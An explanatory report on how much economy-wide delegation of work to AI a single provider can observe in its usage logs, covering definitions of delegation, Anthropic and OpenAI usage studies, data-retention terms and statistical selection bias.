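# What a single AI provider can and cannot see of economy-wide delegation to AI

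## Define the share of work handed to AI, and who can observe it

An AI provider is a company that runs AI models as a service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. It receives requests from people and their software, runs a model on them and returns the answers. The records it stores of this traffic are called usage logs. People first used these systems to ask questions, but now they also hand over work, such as drafting a contract, sorting a month of invoices, or writing and testing a program. Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system so that a person no longer does it, or only checks it.

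It is hard to find out how much of a given kind of work an economy has handed to AI, because nobody keeps a register. A single AI provider handles many requests, but its customers also use other companies' models, and a great deal of work never reaches any provider.

### From advice to a decision handed over

A manager who has to choose a supplier can ask a model what to look for in the bids and then compare them herself. That doesn't count as delegation, because she is only taking advice and still does the work. If the model writes the comparison, that counts as delegation once all she does is check it before she signs. If the model picks the supplier and places the order, and she learns of it from the invoice, that also counts as delegation.

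Engineers have long used finer scales than this. Sheridan and Verplank's classic scale has ten levels, which *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) summarises as running from a human who makes and carries out every decision to a computer that acts alone and informs the human only if it decides to. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own) by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission. The paper lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem at that level. Someone who approves forty recommendations in a morning may have little real control over the decisions. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies economists' distinction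 between formal and real authority to AI, and says that a system that draws up the options can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Whether that has happened in a given case depends on what people do after the AI's answer arrives, which a provider's log doesn't record.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a stricter definition of delegation, which includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) often wanted an AI to do large parts of an activity while they kept authority over the decisions that mattered. Under the stricter definition, they would have delegated rather little.

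Estimates of delegation depend heavily on how it is defined. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models rate 18,796 task descriptions from a United States database of occupations on four levels. At the lowest level, an agent has no useful role. At the second, it assists while a person produces the output, as when a model helps a radiologist write a report faster. At the third, partial delegation, the agent completes substantial steps alone, but a person still does an essential step or reviews and corrects the result. At the fourth, full delegation, the person only assigns the task and accepts the outcome. When the ratings were weighted by employment in 146 countries, 35.2% of task time was at least partly delegable and 2.5% was fully delegable, a fourteenfold difference for the same technology. The definition used here falls somewhere between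 the two, because it includes work that a person reviews but excludes work in which a person must still do an essential step.

### Why a total could matter when each case is harmless

The best-known reason for asking about the total comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to run. If AI replaces the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to look after its citizens, much as states that live on oil revenue do today. Firms that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to firms that don't. Economic power is then used to influence law and culture, so a loss in one area speeds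 up losses in the others, until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or affect outcomes. All this can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its user asked, and a reviewer who read the manager's exchange about suppliers would find only good service.

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that the argument supports its conclusion. If AI systems do what their owners want, he argues, people lose their wages, but the income goes to the people who still own the capital. Those who hold office or run the AI companies also keep their positions, with truthful AI advisers to warn them of trouble. The likely result is then extreme concentration of power, which is bad but different from the disempowerment of everyone. He guesses that the disempowerment of everyone despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either concentrated power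 or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that handing decisions to competent, well-aligned AI might be very good.

The objection weakens the forecast more than the case for counting. If power became concentrated through millions of ordinary delegations, that would also be invisible in any one of them. Davidson also expects that a slow process would leave time to understand it and respond, which requires someone who can see it happening. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems. That number could not settle the dispute, because a high share is compatible with firm human control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules.

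### A fraction, and the half of it that logs lack

The delegated share is the part of all instances of a given kind of work in an economy that AI performs. For one kind of work, one place and one period:

delegated share = A ÷ (A + H)

The share of work handed to AI is A / (A + H), where A is the number of instances that AI performs and H is the number that people perform. If the work is deciding insurance claims, the denominator is the total number of claims decided that year.

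A provider's logs contain some of A and none of H. In the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) classed 45% of conversations in the Claude app as automated, meaning that the user asks for a finished task and contributes little else ("translate this document"). The denominator is conversations with Claude, so the figure would have been the same if human translators had worked through a hundred times as many documents that month. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño use all work as their denominator, but their numerator is the work agents could do, and they describe the result as an upper bound on delegation. It is an upper bound only if people don't hand over work that agents do badly.

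The denominator can also change. Suppose a shop's staff write 100 product descriptions a year, and an AI then writes 900 more that nobody would have paid for before. The delegated share is 90%, even though the staff still write 100.

### What to count

An instance can be a conversation, a request, a token, a task or a decision, and the measured share depends heavily on which one is counted. In the *Economic Index June 2026 report* (Anthropic, 2026), the median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat app or in Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks. In Claude Code, a tool that works through a job on its own, the median session that produces a blog post contains a single human prompt. If one typical post comes from each route, the two are equal when counted by posts, but the chat or Cowork conversation accounts for 93% of the human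 prompts, even though the person who used Claude Code handed over more of the job.

Counting every request a model receives causes the opposite error. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents delegate to other agents, so one instruction from a person may set off many requests that no person made.

Tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, measure computing effort. Anthropic found that, among work conversations, building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. A token count therefore gives one app the same weight as fifteen or more explanations. Token use rises only loosely with the wage of the occupation that normally does the work. Conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, though pharmacists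 earn nearly three times as much.

Hours seem a more natural measure, but they can also mislead. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the hours of interactive AI agents at the company outnumbered employees' hours six to one, making up 86% of the total. The agents' share of the work could differ, because an agent's hour may not produce the same amount as a person's, and people spend some of their hours supervising. Even among non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week.

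That leaves tasks and decisions, which come closest to what people mean by work. These can also give different shares. If a loan application involves ten tasks and AI does nine of them before an officer decides, the delegated share is 90% by tasks but zero by decisions, provided the officer really decides. The decision is the better unit for assessing the worry that Kulveit and colleagues raise, but it is also the hardest to find in a log, because a request for a recommendation looks the same whether the user weighs the answer or just forwards it.

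### Who is in a position to look

A single conversation gives the narrowest view, since it shows the text of one exchange but not how many others resemble it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the disempowerment that researchers can study in individual interactions from the more permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. One provider receives all its own customers' requests and can count and compare those it keeps. Pooled data from all providers would include the traffic of customers who use several of them (multi-homing), but not the work that people do unaided. A statistical agency surveys samples of firms and households and has employment and output figures that can supply a denominator for the share, but it learns little about what the AI did in any given case.

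The data a provider receives depends on how a request reaches the model. Software usually calls a model through an API, an interface for programs. A firm can buy API access from the model's developer (a first-party API) or from a cloud company that offers the same model. It can also buy a product, such as a legal research tool, from an intermediary whose software calls a developer's model. Some models are open-weight, meaning the developer has published their parameters and anyone with the hardware can run them.

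| Route | Path of a request | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | person → provider's app → model | the provider |
| First-party API | firm's software → provider's API → model | the firm and the provider |
| Cloud company | firm's software → cloud service → model | the firm and the cloud company; the model's developer only as far as the contracts allow |
| Intermediary product | person → intermediary's product → API or cloud service → model | the intermediary and whoever runs the model, who may not know the end user |
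| Private machine | person → open-weight model on own hardware | whoever controls the machine |

Anthropic's June 2026 figures cover its own apps, Claude Code and the first-party API, which it defines as traffic routed directly through Anthropic. They therefore describe the upper rows of the table, plus whatever intermediaries send through that API. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic found automated patterns in 77% of business uses of the API, compared with about 50% in the Claude app. Anyone who had only the app's logs would have substantially underestimated how much of businesses' Claude use was automated, because of selection bias (the traffic they could see differs systematically from the rest).

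Even a provider that counts its own logs perfectly misses four kinds of delegation. It has no logs of some enterprise traffic, because the customer's contract forbids storing it or because the traffic runs through a cloud company. It also can't see the work customers give to competitors' models, or the work done by models on private hardware, which send no requests to any provider. Finally, an AI may write a script that sorts a firm's invoices every night for years without calling a model again, so the provider logs a single session for thousands of later instances of the task.

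### Level, trend and composition

These gaps generally distort the level of delegation, meaning the share of work delegated at a given date, more than its trend. Every gap lowers the measured level because the missing AI work is left out of the numerator. The trend can still be accurate if the provider's logs capture a constant fraction of all AI work. If that fraction stays at a fifth, a doubling in the logs means total AI work has doubled. But if it falls from a fifth to a tenth while the total doubles, the logs stay flat and the provider sees no growth.

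Composition means which tasks people delegate, who delegates them and how completely. It can appear to change when users simply move between routes, such as the app and the API. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of use in the Claude app in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, and that coding was moving from the app to the API. Some of the apparent increase in variety may therefore just reflect programmers leaving the app.

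The same doubt applies to the degree of delegation. In the Claude app, the automated share of use fell four percentage points to 45% in November 2025, and Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that collaborative use rose slightly again in February. By those numbers, people were delegating a little less. But by June the company was describing rapid growth in Claude Code and Cowork, and sessions that increasingly consisted of long tasks the model carries out by itself, so the heaviest delegators may have stopped using the chat app.

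## Count delegation in one provider's logs and test whose work they represent

To find out whether its heaviest delegators have left the chat app, a provider has to count delegation across all its products. It has to do this without having staff read millions of private conversations, so Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI models to read them. The resulting statistics are detailed, but each company's cover only its own users, and it is uncertain how well those users represent everyone else.

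### How conversations become statistics

Anthropic starts with a sample of Claude conversations. In Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Deep Ganguli, who leads the company's societal impacts team, says the first sample had around a million conversations over seven days, filtered down to those about work. For its September 2025 report, Anthropic excluded conversations it had flagged as possible safety violations, then again drew a million at random from a single week.

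A sample from one week can misrepresent the year. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations in the Claude app in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) attributes part of the drop to students in some countries being on winter break. The company has since switched to daily sampling. It found that requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the United States tax deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from that week alone would have greatly overstated how much tax work people give to Claude.

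A model then summarizes each sampled conversation, leaving out details that could identify anyone. Anthropic's system for this is Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024. Clio converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts of similar meaning, and groups nearby summaries into clusters. A model names each cluster, for example "debug web applications", and a final check removes clusters whose names would reveal too much about someone. For the Economic Index, Anthropic also has Claude answer set questions about each anonymized transcript, such as whether Claude succeeded and how long a person would have needed without AI.

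The label most relevant to delegation describes how the user and Claude divide the work. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, Claude does the task, but the user comes back with corrections. Anthropic calls both patterns automation. It calls a conversation augmentation when the user works through a task with Claude, asks it to explain something, or has it check work they did themselves.

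These labels depend on which model assigns them. Between its second and third reports, Anthropic changed its classifier from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4. When it ran both on the August 2025 data, the older model classed 45% of conversations as automated and the newer one 49%. Anthropic reported a four-point drop in automation for November 2025, and a change of classifier alone could produce a shift of that size.

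Anthropic also matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the United States government's database of occupations, which lists the tasks in each job. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, describe this as embedding the conversation and the task descriptions in the same space and picking the nearest task. The matching seems to favour generic tasks. Yin and Ogut cite Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher, who found that classifiers had assigned more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations to the task "Edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6% of workers have jobs that include it. If a claims handler asks for help wording a rejection letter, the conversation may well end up in that category, which wouldn't show that it was related to insurance.

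Claude Code, an agent, splits a programming job into many small API calls, and the March 2026 report counts them as separate tasks, so one delegated job is counted as many. The split may also hide how much the person delegated. Anthropic found that the automated share of first-party API traffic dropped sharply between November and February, as Claude Code grew to a large part of that traffic. The share may have fallen because a classifier labels each call on its own, and a call from the middle of a long job can look like one round of a collaboration. Anthropic doesn't offer this explanation, but it seems likelier than businesses suddenly becoming more hands-on.

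Anthropic drops small groups of conversations before publishing. In the September 2025 report, any combination of place and task needed at least 15 conversations from 5 accounts, and a cluster of similar requests needed 500 conversations from 250 accounts. These minimums protect privacy, but they also remove cases where a few customers delegate a great deal. Suppose 200 insurers have handed all their claims to Claude. If Anthropic applies the cluster rule to its business customers too, that work won't appear as a cluster, even if the insurers send millions of claims.

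OpenAI uses similar methods. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used automated classifiers to label messages by topic and purpose, so no researcher saw the text. They excluded users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. To learn about users' jobs, they used a data clean room, a restricted computing environment where researchers can run approved queries on linked records without seeing the records. It returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. The published results cover only five broad occupation groups, which are too coarse to show how much of any particular job people delegate.

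### Which products the counts include

| Study | Period | Products sampled |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *How People Use ChatGPT* | May 2024 to June 2025 | ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | August 2025 | Claude app (Free and Pro); first-party API, from customers who account for about half of its usage |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 5 to 12 February 2026 | Claude app; first-party API, including Claude Code traffic |
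| Anthropic, June 2026 | daily samples in spring 2026 | chat and Cowork; Claude Code; first-party API |

The ChatGPT study covers plans that individuals buy. If a bank gives ten thousand employees ChatGPT through a company contract, the study includes none of that use, but it does include employees' use of private accounts at work. Anthropic describes its app data as capturing consumer use and its first-party API data as capturing mostly business use. The API data gives Anthropic's reports a view of firms that the ChatGPT study lacks.

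But the view is partial. In September 2025 Anthropic didn't say which API customers made up the half it left out, only that its analysis was consistent with its contracts. If those customers had asked for stricter privacy terms, as banks and hospitals tend to, the sample would lean towards firms with less sensitive work. The main text of the June 2026 report lists products but not the subscription plans it includes, so we can't tell from it how the company treats Enterprise accounts.

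The categories also change between reports. Anthropic included Claude Code's traffic in the API sample in March but reported it separately in June, so the API figures in the two reports cover different sets of customers.

### What many conversations add to one

A single session can show that somebody used one instruction to get a blog post from Claude Code. It takes many sessions to show that this is typical of Claude Code, and that people who write posts in chat or Cowork usually go back and forth many times. With enough sessions of both kinds, Anthropic could also investigate why they differ.

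It had a classifier rate how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 types of output, and the average gap was 0.37 points. About a third of the gap came from people using Claude Code to make different things, and the rest came from people delegating more of the same tasks. Differences in which models people used explain only part of the gap. The more capable Opus models served 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that ran on Sonnet, a cheaper model.

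How much work people delegate to AI depends on the product as well as the task. A firm that moves its staff from a chat window to an agent may delegate far more of the same work.

Large samples can also be used to test whether people do less when Claude produces more. Anthropic compared conversations about the tasks of well-paid and badly paid occupations and found that Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn in the well-paid group, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns, so the extra output came with more user involvement. Logs also show growth that no participant could notice, since a firm that asks for a draft of a cold email can't see how many other firms are doing the same. In its March report, Anthropic found that the share of API traffic devoted to automated sales outreach had at least doubled in three months, as had the share devoted to automated trading and market monitoring.

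Some published figures are easy to mistake for the share of work that people delegate to AI. The March report found that Claude has performed at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs. A task counts toward that figure once it has appeared in Claude's traffic. The figure doesn't measure how often people still do those tasks themselves, and because it is cumulative, it can't fall even if everyone goes back to working without AI.

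The autonomy score doesn't account for what users do with the result afterward. A user who gives Claude Code one instruction and then spends an afternoon rewriting the result gets the same score as a user who publishes it without reading it.

### What users told Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic started asking its users about their work. Each month it invites a small random group of people who have had a personal account for at least two weeks, and it links their answers to their sessions. For the June report, it sampled up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June and excluded people with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 respondents. Most of the Index describes conversations, but the linked results describe people, because the cap means that a programmer who ran 300 sessions counts for no more than a teacher who ran 20.

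The survey asks respondents what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, and what share it could do in a year. Close to six in ten picked a higher band for next year than for today, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. People whose sessions were more automated gave higher shares. Anthropic offers two explanations but can't tell which is right. People who hand over whole tasks may find out what AI can do, or people who already believe in AI may be more willing to hand tasks over.

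Respondents were asked how much of their work AI could do, so their answers don't measure how much they delegate, even though they take into account work done without AI. The shares they named were higher than the usage data for their occupations would suggest. The logs may miss some delegation, or people may not delegate much of the work they think AI could do. Anthropic suggests that the shares differ because nobody does every task listed for their occupation and because the survey reaches people who use AI more than most.

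The survey reaches an unusual group. Women make up 12% of the linked sample. About 30% of respondents work in computing, compared with 4% of employed Americans, and 23% are managers, compared with 7%. People who don't use Claude, or who use it only through an employer's account, don't get an invitation.

### Whose work the logs represent

Economists have begun to use conversation logs to score each occupation's exposure to AI, and then to check whether employment falls in the occupations with high scores. If the logs measured a stable feature of the occupations, the choice of provider would matter little. Yin and Ogut, of Northwestern University and the American Institutes for Research, tested how much it matters.

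They begin by comparing each occupation's place in the logs with its place in the workforce:

ψ = (occupation's share of a platform's conversations) ÷ (occupation's share of employment)

A ψ of 1 means that an occupation's tasks are as common in the logs as its workers are in the economy. Yin and Ogut take employment shares from the United States Bureau of Labor Statistics and conversation shares from Anthropic's February 2026 data, which give these ratios for some of the 22 broad occupational groups:

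| Occupational group | % of employment | % of Claude app | ψ, app | % of first-party API | ψ, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4 | 32.3 | 9.5 | 51.7 | 15.2 |
| Arts, design and media | 1.4 | 10.4 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Education and library | 5.8 | 13.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Office and administrative | 11.8 | 9.4 | 0.8 | 17.6 | 1.5 |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
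| Transportation | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Yin and Ogut say that the ratio spans a factor of 72 from the lowest group to the highest, but in their own table, the ratio for computing in the Claude app is more than 300 times the ratio for transportation. The imbalance also differs between two products of the same company. Teaching tasks are over-represented in the app and under-represented in the API, and the reverse is true of office work.

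The classifier assigns a conversation to the occupation that normally does the task, whoever asked for it, so ψ can misrepresent who the users are. Management tasks make up about 4% of app conversations, which gives managers a ψ of 0.6 and makes them seem scarce. Yet nearly a quarter of the people in Anthropic's linked survey are managers. They presumably use Claude for tasks that O*NET lists under other occupations, such as writing code and editing reports. Yin and Ogut's ratio therefore reflects both who uses Claude and what they use it for, although Yin and Ogut write of the composition of the user base.

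The main test used records of 13.1 million people from the American Community Survey, a yearly government household survey, for 2015 to 2024. It checked whether employment after 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, changed more in occupations with high exposure scores than in those with low ones. The test was run with each of ten exposure scores. Some were plain conversation shares from different Claude products and dates. Others came from Microsoft's Copilot or used a method by Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic that combines conversation shares with ratings of what a language model could do.

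An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points in the earliest Claude app data and 0.22 points in the latest. Only the date of the conversations differed, and these two estimates produce the paper's headline range of 1.9 to 1. The range excludes the scores that Yin and Ogut had corrected for the make-up of the workforce, one of which gave a fall of only 0.01 points.

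Using Massenkoff and McCrory's method, Yin and Ogut found that employment fell with exposure when they took the conversation shares from the Claude app, and rose with exposure when they took them from the API. This happened in each of the three releases that had data on both. They attribute the reversal to the difference in users, because the same company supplied both sets of data and ran the same classifier over them.

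The evidence for that result is weak because none of the positive API estimates differs reliably from zero. The app data therefore show a small decline, while the API data show no clear effect. The reversal also depends on how the measure is built. With plain conversation shares, the API data give clear negative estimates of 0.14 and 0.15 points, much like the app data. None of these numbers is a safe estimate of AI's effect on jobs. In one part of the paper, the exposed occupations seem to have been on the same path as the rest before 2022, but in another, six of the ten versions fail that check. The choice of logs still matters, since a researcher with the app data could report a loss of jobs that a researcher with the API data would not find.

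### What reweighting repairs

Researchers can weight logs that over-represent some occupations, as pollsters weight a sample with too many graduates. Yin and Ogut model the score a researcher gets from a platform as the occupation's true exposure multiplied by ψ, which reflects how over- or under-represented the occupation is on the platform, plus a term for the particular tasks its members bring there, plus noise. Dividing the score by ψ corrects for having too many programmers and too few cooks.

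The correction shrinks the estimated fall in employment from 0.139 to 0.010 points, or by 93%, for the Anthropic-based score. For Copilot, whose conversations are spread across occupations a little more like the workforce, the estimate shrinks from 0.191 to 0.110 points, or by 42%. The top-ranked occupations include statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries before the correction, and are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers afterwards. These last three jobs employ very large numbers of people who are hard to find in Claude's logs.

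Dividing by ψ corrects only the mix of occupations. It doesn't correct distortions in which tasks people within an occupation bring to the platform. Suppose accountants spend a tenth of their time on email, but six tenths of their conversations with Claude are about email. Even with accountants weighted correctly in the economy, the data would greatly overstate email's share of their work. Data from a representative sample of workers, broken down by the same list of tasks, could correct this, but nobody has it.

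Yin and Ogut therefore treat the original and reweighted estimates as the ends of a range that should contain the true value. This works only if the distortion within occupations runs in the same direction as the distortion between them. They find that plausible because early adopters probably choose the most beneficial uses in both cases. But the assumption could easily fail. For example, a law firm that forbids its staff to upload contracts would send Claude its routine correspondence but not its most delegable work. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that the assumption can't be verified with current data.

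If a researcher applies the correction to plain conversation shares by dividing them by ψ, the result is just each occupation's share of employment, with no information left about who uses AI. Yin and Ogut note this, and it is why the method needs an outside rating of what AI can do in each job. But the correction also removes some real differences in AI use. Programmers may fill Claude's logs partly because they hand over more of their work than cooks do, in which case a high ψ is itself a sign of delegation. In a population survey that Yin and Ogut cite, 48% of computing workers used generative AI at work, about four times the rate in a group of service jobs that includes food preparation. Conversations per worker in the Claude app differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Heavier use by each programmer could explain part of the remaining gap, and Claude's popularity with programmers another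 part, but the two can't be separated using the logs.

Weighting also can't correct for people who are missing from the logs entirely. Yin and Ogut point out that logs miss people who never use AI and workers whose tasks have moved to AI so completely that they no longer have the job. If a call centre replaces its staff with a system built on another company's model, those workers were the clearest case of delegation in the economy, but they don't appear in Claude's app data.

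### Why more conversations don't help

A provider might answer that it has hundreds of millions of conversations, far more than any survey. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in 2018, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, why this helps much less than one would think. He split the error of an average into parts:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

The error is the average among the observed cases minus the true average. Coverage, f, is the fraction of the whole population that the observer has. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much the trait varies. The correlation, ρ, is between having the trait and being observed, across the whole population. It is close to zero in a random sample because chance decides which cases are included, whereas customers' choices decide which cases enter a provider's logs. The number of observations enters the formula only through f.

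Suppose people bring ten million tasks to AI systems of any kind, and one provider receives a million of them, so f is 0.1. The trait is that the person hands over the whole task, which happens in 30% of the ten million. Suppose also that ρ is 0.05, a correlation too weak to see on a scatter plot. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no trait with a 30% share is 0.46, and the square root of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 is 3. The error is then 0.05 × 3 × 0.46, or about 7 percentage points, so the provider measures 37%. If it treated its million tasks as a random sample, it would report a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

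The same formula gives the size of the random sample that would do equally well. A random sample of n cases has a typical error of σ ÷ √n, and setting this equal to the error above gives:

n_eff = [f ÷ (1 − f)] ÷ ρ²

With f = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the effective sample size is 0.111 ÷ 0.0025, or about 44. An estimate from a million logged tasks is then about as accurate as one from 44 tasks picked at random from all ten million. With the same correlation, the effective sample size would be 400 if the provider logged half of all tasks, and only 3,600 if it logged nine tenths.

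The assumed correlation isn't extreme. It corresponds to people delegating 37% of tasks inside the logs and 29% outside them. The gap in automated use between Anthropic's API and app in August 2025 was more than three times as wide. The real problem is also harder than this example, which leaves out all the work that people do without AI. The delegated share must include that work in its denominator.

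Bradley and colleagues (2021) reported in *Nature* that a survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated the share of American adults who had had a first dose of a Covid vaccine by 17 percentage points by May 2021. A panel run by Axios and the polling firm Ipsos had only about 1,000 responses a week but put much more effort into recruiting a representative group, and its estimate was close to the official figure. At its worst, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of about ten people.

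Bradley and colleagues could work this out because the government later published how many people had received a vaccine dose. ρ depends on cases the observer doesn't have, so calculating it requires an outside count. Nobody keeps such a count of delegated tasks, so a provider can't tell whether its own ρ is 0.05 or 0.005. In the example above, the smaller value would raise the effective sample from 44 to about 4,400.

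### Where the logs are still strong evidence

A provider can still use its logs to describe its own users. If the question is how people who use Claude Code divide the work with it, Anthropic's logs are close to a full count, so f is near 1 and the selection problem almost disappears. Yin and Ogut themselves say that logs are informative about active users, at a scale and frequency that surveys can't match.

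Logs can also measure a change in a share more accurately than the share itself. If the error in the example stays at seven points, a rise from 37% to 47% in the logs means the true share also rose by ten points. Between late 2024 and August 2025, directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% of use in the Claude app. Anthropic checked that the increase appeared across many kinds of occupation and did not come from a change in the mix of tasks. The classifier alone is unlikely to explain an increase of that size.

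But the error stays constant only while the users stay broadly the same. Yin and Ogut ranked occupations by their share of Claude conversations and divided the ranking into quarters. From November 2025 to February 2026, when Anthropic launched no major product, 86% of occupations stayed in the same quarter. From February to August 2025, a longer period that included the launch of Claude Code, only 63% did. Usage changed even in the period without a major launch. Sign-ups increased around February, and the new users were more casual, so personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total.

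A provider knows when each account opened, so unlike an outside researcher, it can compare newer and longer-standing users doing similar work. In its March report, Anthropic found that people who had joined at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference shrank to about 3 points when it compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and was 4 points after it also allowed for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation. The longer-standing users were also less inclined to hand over whole tasks. But those who joined early were different from the start, and those who gave up on Claude are no longer in the data, so this doesn't show that people delegate less as they gain experience. Following the same accounts month by month would show whether individuals change their habits, though it would still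 lose the ones who leave.

Selection bias also can't make a provider's count exceed the economy-wide total. If a provider's logs for one year contain two million insurance claims that its model decided, and the labels are right, then AI decided at least two million claims that year, whoever the provider's customers are.

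## Account for enterprise traffic the provider does not keep

Without a record of the insurance claims its model decided, a provider cannot count them. For much business traffic, it either has no record or has promised to use its records only for other purposes. Many of the customers who want such terms are banks, hospitals and law firms, so the uncounted work probably includes many decisions about loans, patients and legal disputes.

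### Four things that can happen to a request

Suppose a bank's software asks Claude to assess a loan application. There are four possibilities:

1. A cloud company runs the model, and Anthropic never receives the text.
2. Anthropic runs the model and returns the answer, but stores neither the request nor the answer.
3. Anthropic stores both, but may use them only for safety work.
4. Anthropic stores both and may also draw statistics from them, as it does with conversations in the Claude app.

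The loan can appear in a published count of delegated work only in the last case. But whenever Anthropic runs the model itself, its computers process the text, so Anthropic could count the loan if its promises to the bank allowed it.

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, a provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them, with stated exceptions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers have to request ZDR, and Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation. It covers ordinary API calls and Claude Code on commercial accounts, but not the chat products that Anthropic sells to companies. It also excludes features that need storage. For example, Anthropic keeps batches (large sets of requests submitted together) for 29 days and transcripts of its Managed Agents until the customer deletes them. A firm with ZDR may therefore still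 leave records of some of its most heavily delegated work.

Anthropic is less clear than it should be about what it keeps from organisations without ZDR. It writes in the same document that it doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. But when it introduced a 30-day retention rule for those models in June 2026, it told organisations without ZDR that nothing would change for them, which suggests that it was already keeping their content. Its Economic Index has also included first-party API conversations since 2025.

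OpenAI is more explicit. By default it keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of API use for up to 30 days, and these can contain prompts, responses and the labels that classifiers gave them. OpenAI says it uses the logs to enforce its usage policies and limit harm. It doesn't mention research on how customers use the models, so default traffic belongs under safety-only storage unless another contract term allows more.

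Approved customers can choose Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps their content out of the abuse monitoring logs but does not affect other storage. The Responses API, an interface for developers, stores response data for at least 30 days by default. OpenAI's servers may therefore hold a month of work from a customer with Modified Abuse Monitoring, stored for use by the customer's own software. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) turns off that storage too.

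Whether a customer has these terms depends partly on where it is. A customer that wants OpenAI to store its data in Japan, India or Canada, for example, must first have Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR, while American customers can choose local storage without either. A comparison of countries based on the content OpenAI keeps would therefore probably miss more of the work of privacy-conscious firms abroad than of those in the United States.

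An AI developer can sometimes see a customer's text even when the customer buys through a cloud company. When a customer uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the cloud company is the data processor, meaning it handles the data on the customer's behalf. On Microsoft Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS, a separate Amazon offering, Anthropic is the processor. If a firm says it uses Claude through Amazon, either Amazon or Anthropic may be processing its requests.

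| Arrangement | Who stores the content | What the developer may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer apps | the provider | safety work and statistics |
| OpenAI API, default terms | OpenAI, generally for up to 30 days | safety work; statistics not mentioned |
| OpenAI API, Modified Abuse Monitoring | OpenAI, where a feature needs storage | run the feature |
| OpenAI or Anthropic API, ZDR | the customer, if it chooses to | screen requests as they pass through |
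| Claude on Bedrock or Google Cloud | the cloud company or the customer, depending on the cloud's terms | nothing, because it doesn't receive the content |
| Claude on Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS | depends on the customer's terms with Anthropic | as on Anthropic's own API |

Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, explains in an informal answer on its question-and-answer site that ZDR stops its platform from logging prompts but doesn't affect logs that customers keep in their own applications. A bank may therefore have a full record of what it delegated even if no AI company does.

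### What a provider still has under ZDR

Even under ZDR, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. If its automated systems flag a session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can review them. The content kept under ZDR is therefore content flagged as suspicious, and it cannot serve as a sample of ordinary work.

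Providers also keep the data they need for billing. OpenAI uses the term "system data" for account details, usage statistics and billing information that contain no customer content. From this data, OpenAI can tell which companies use its models and how heavily. Anthropic may keep usage statistics from Claude Code if the customer has turned on metrics logging.

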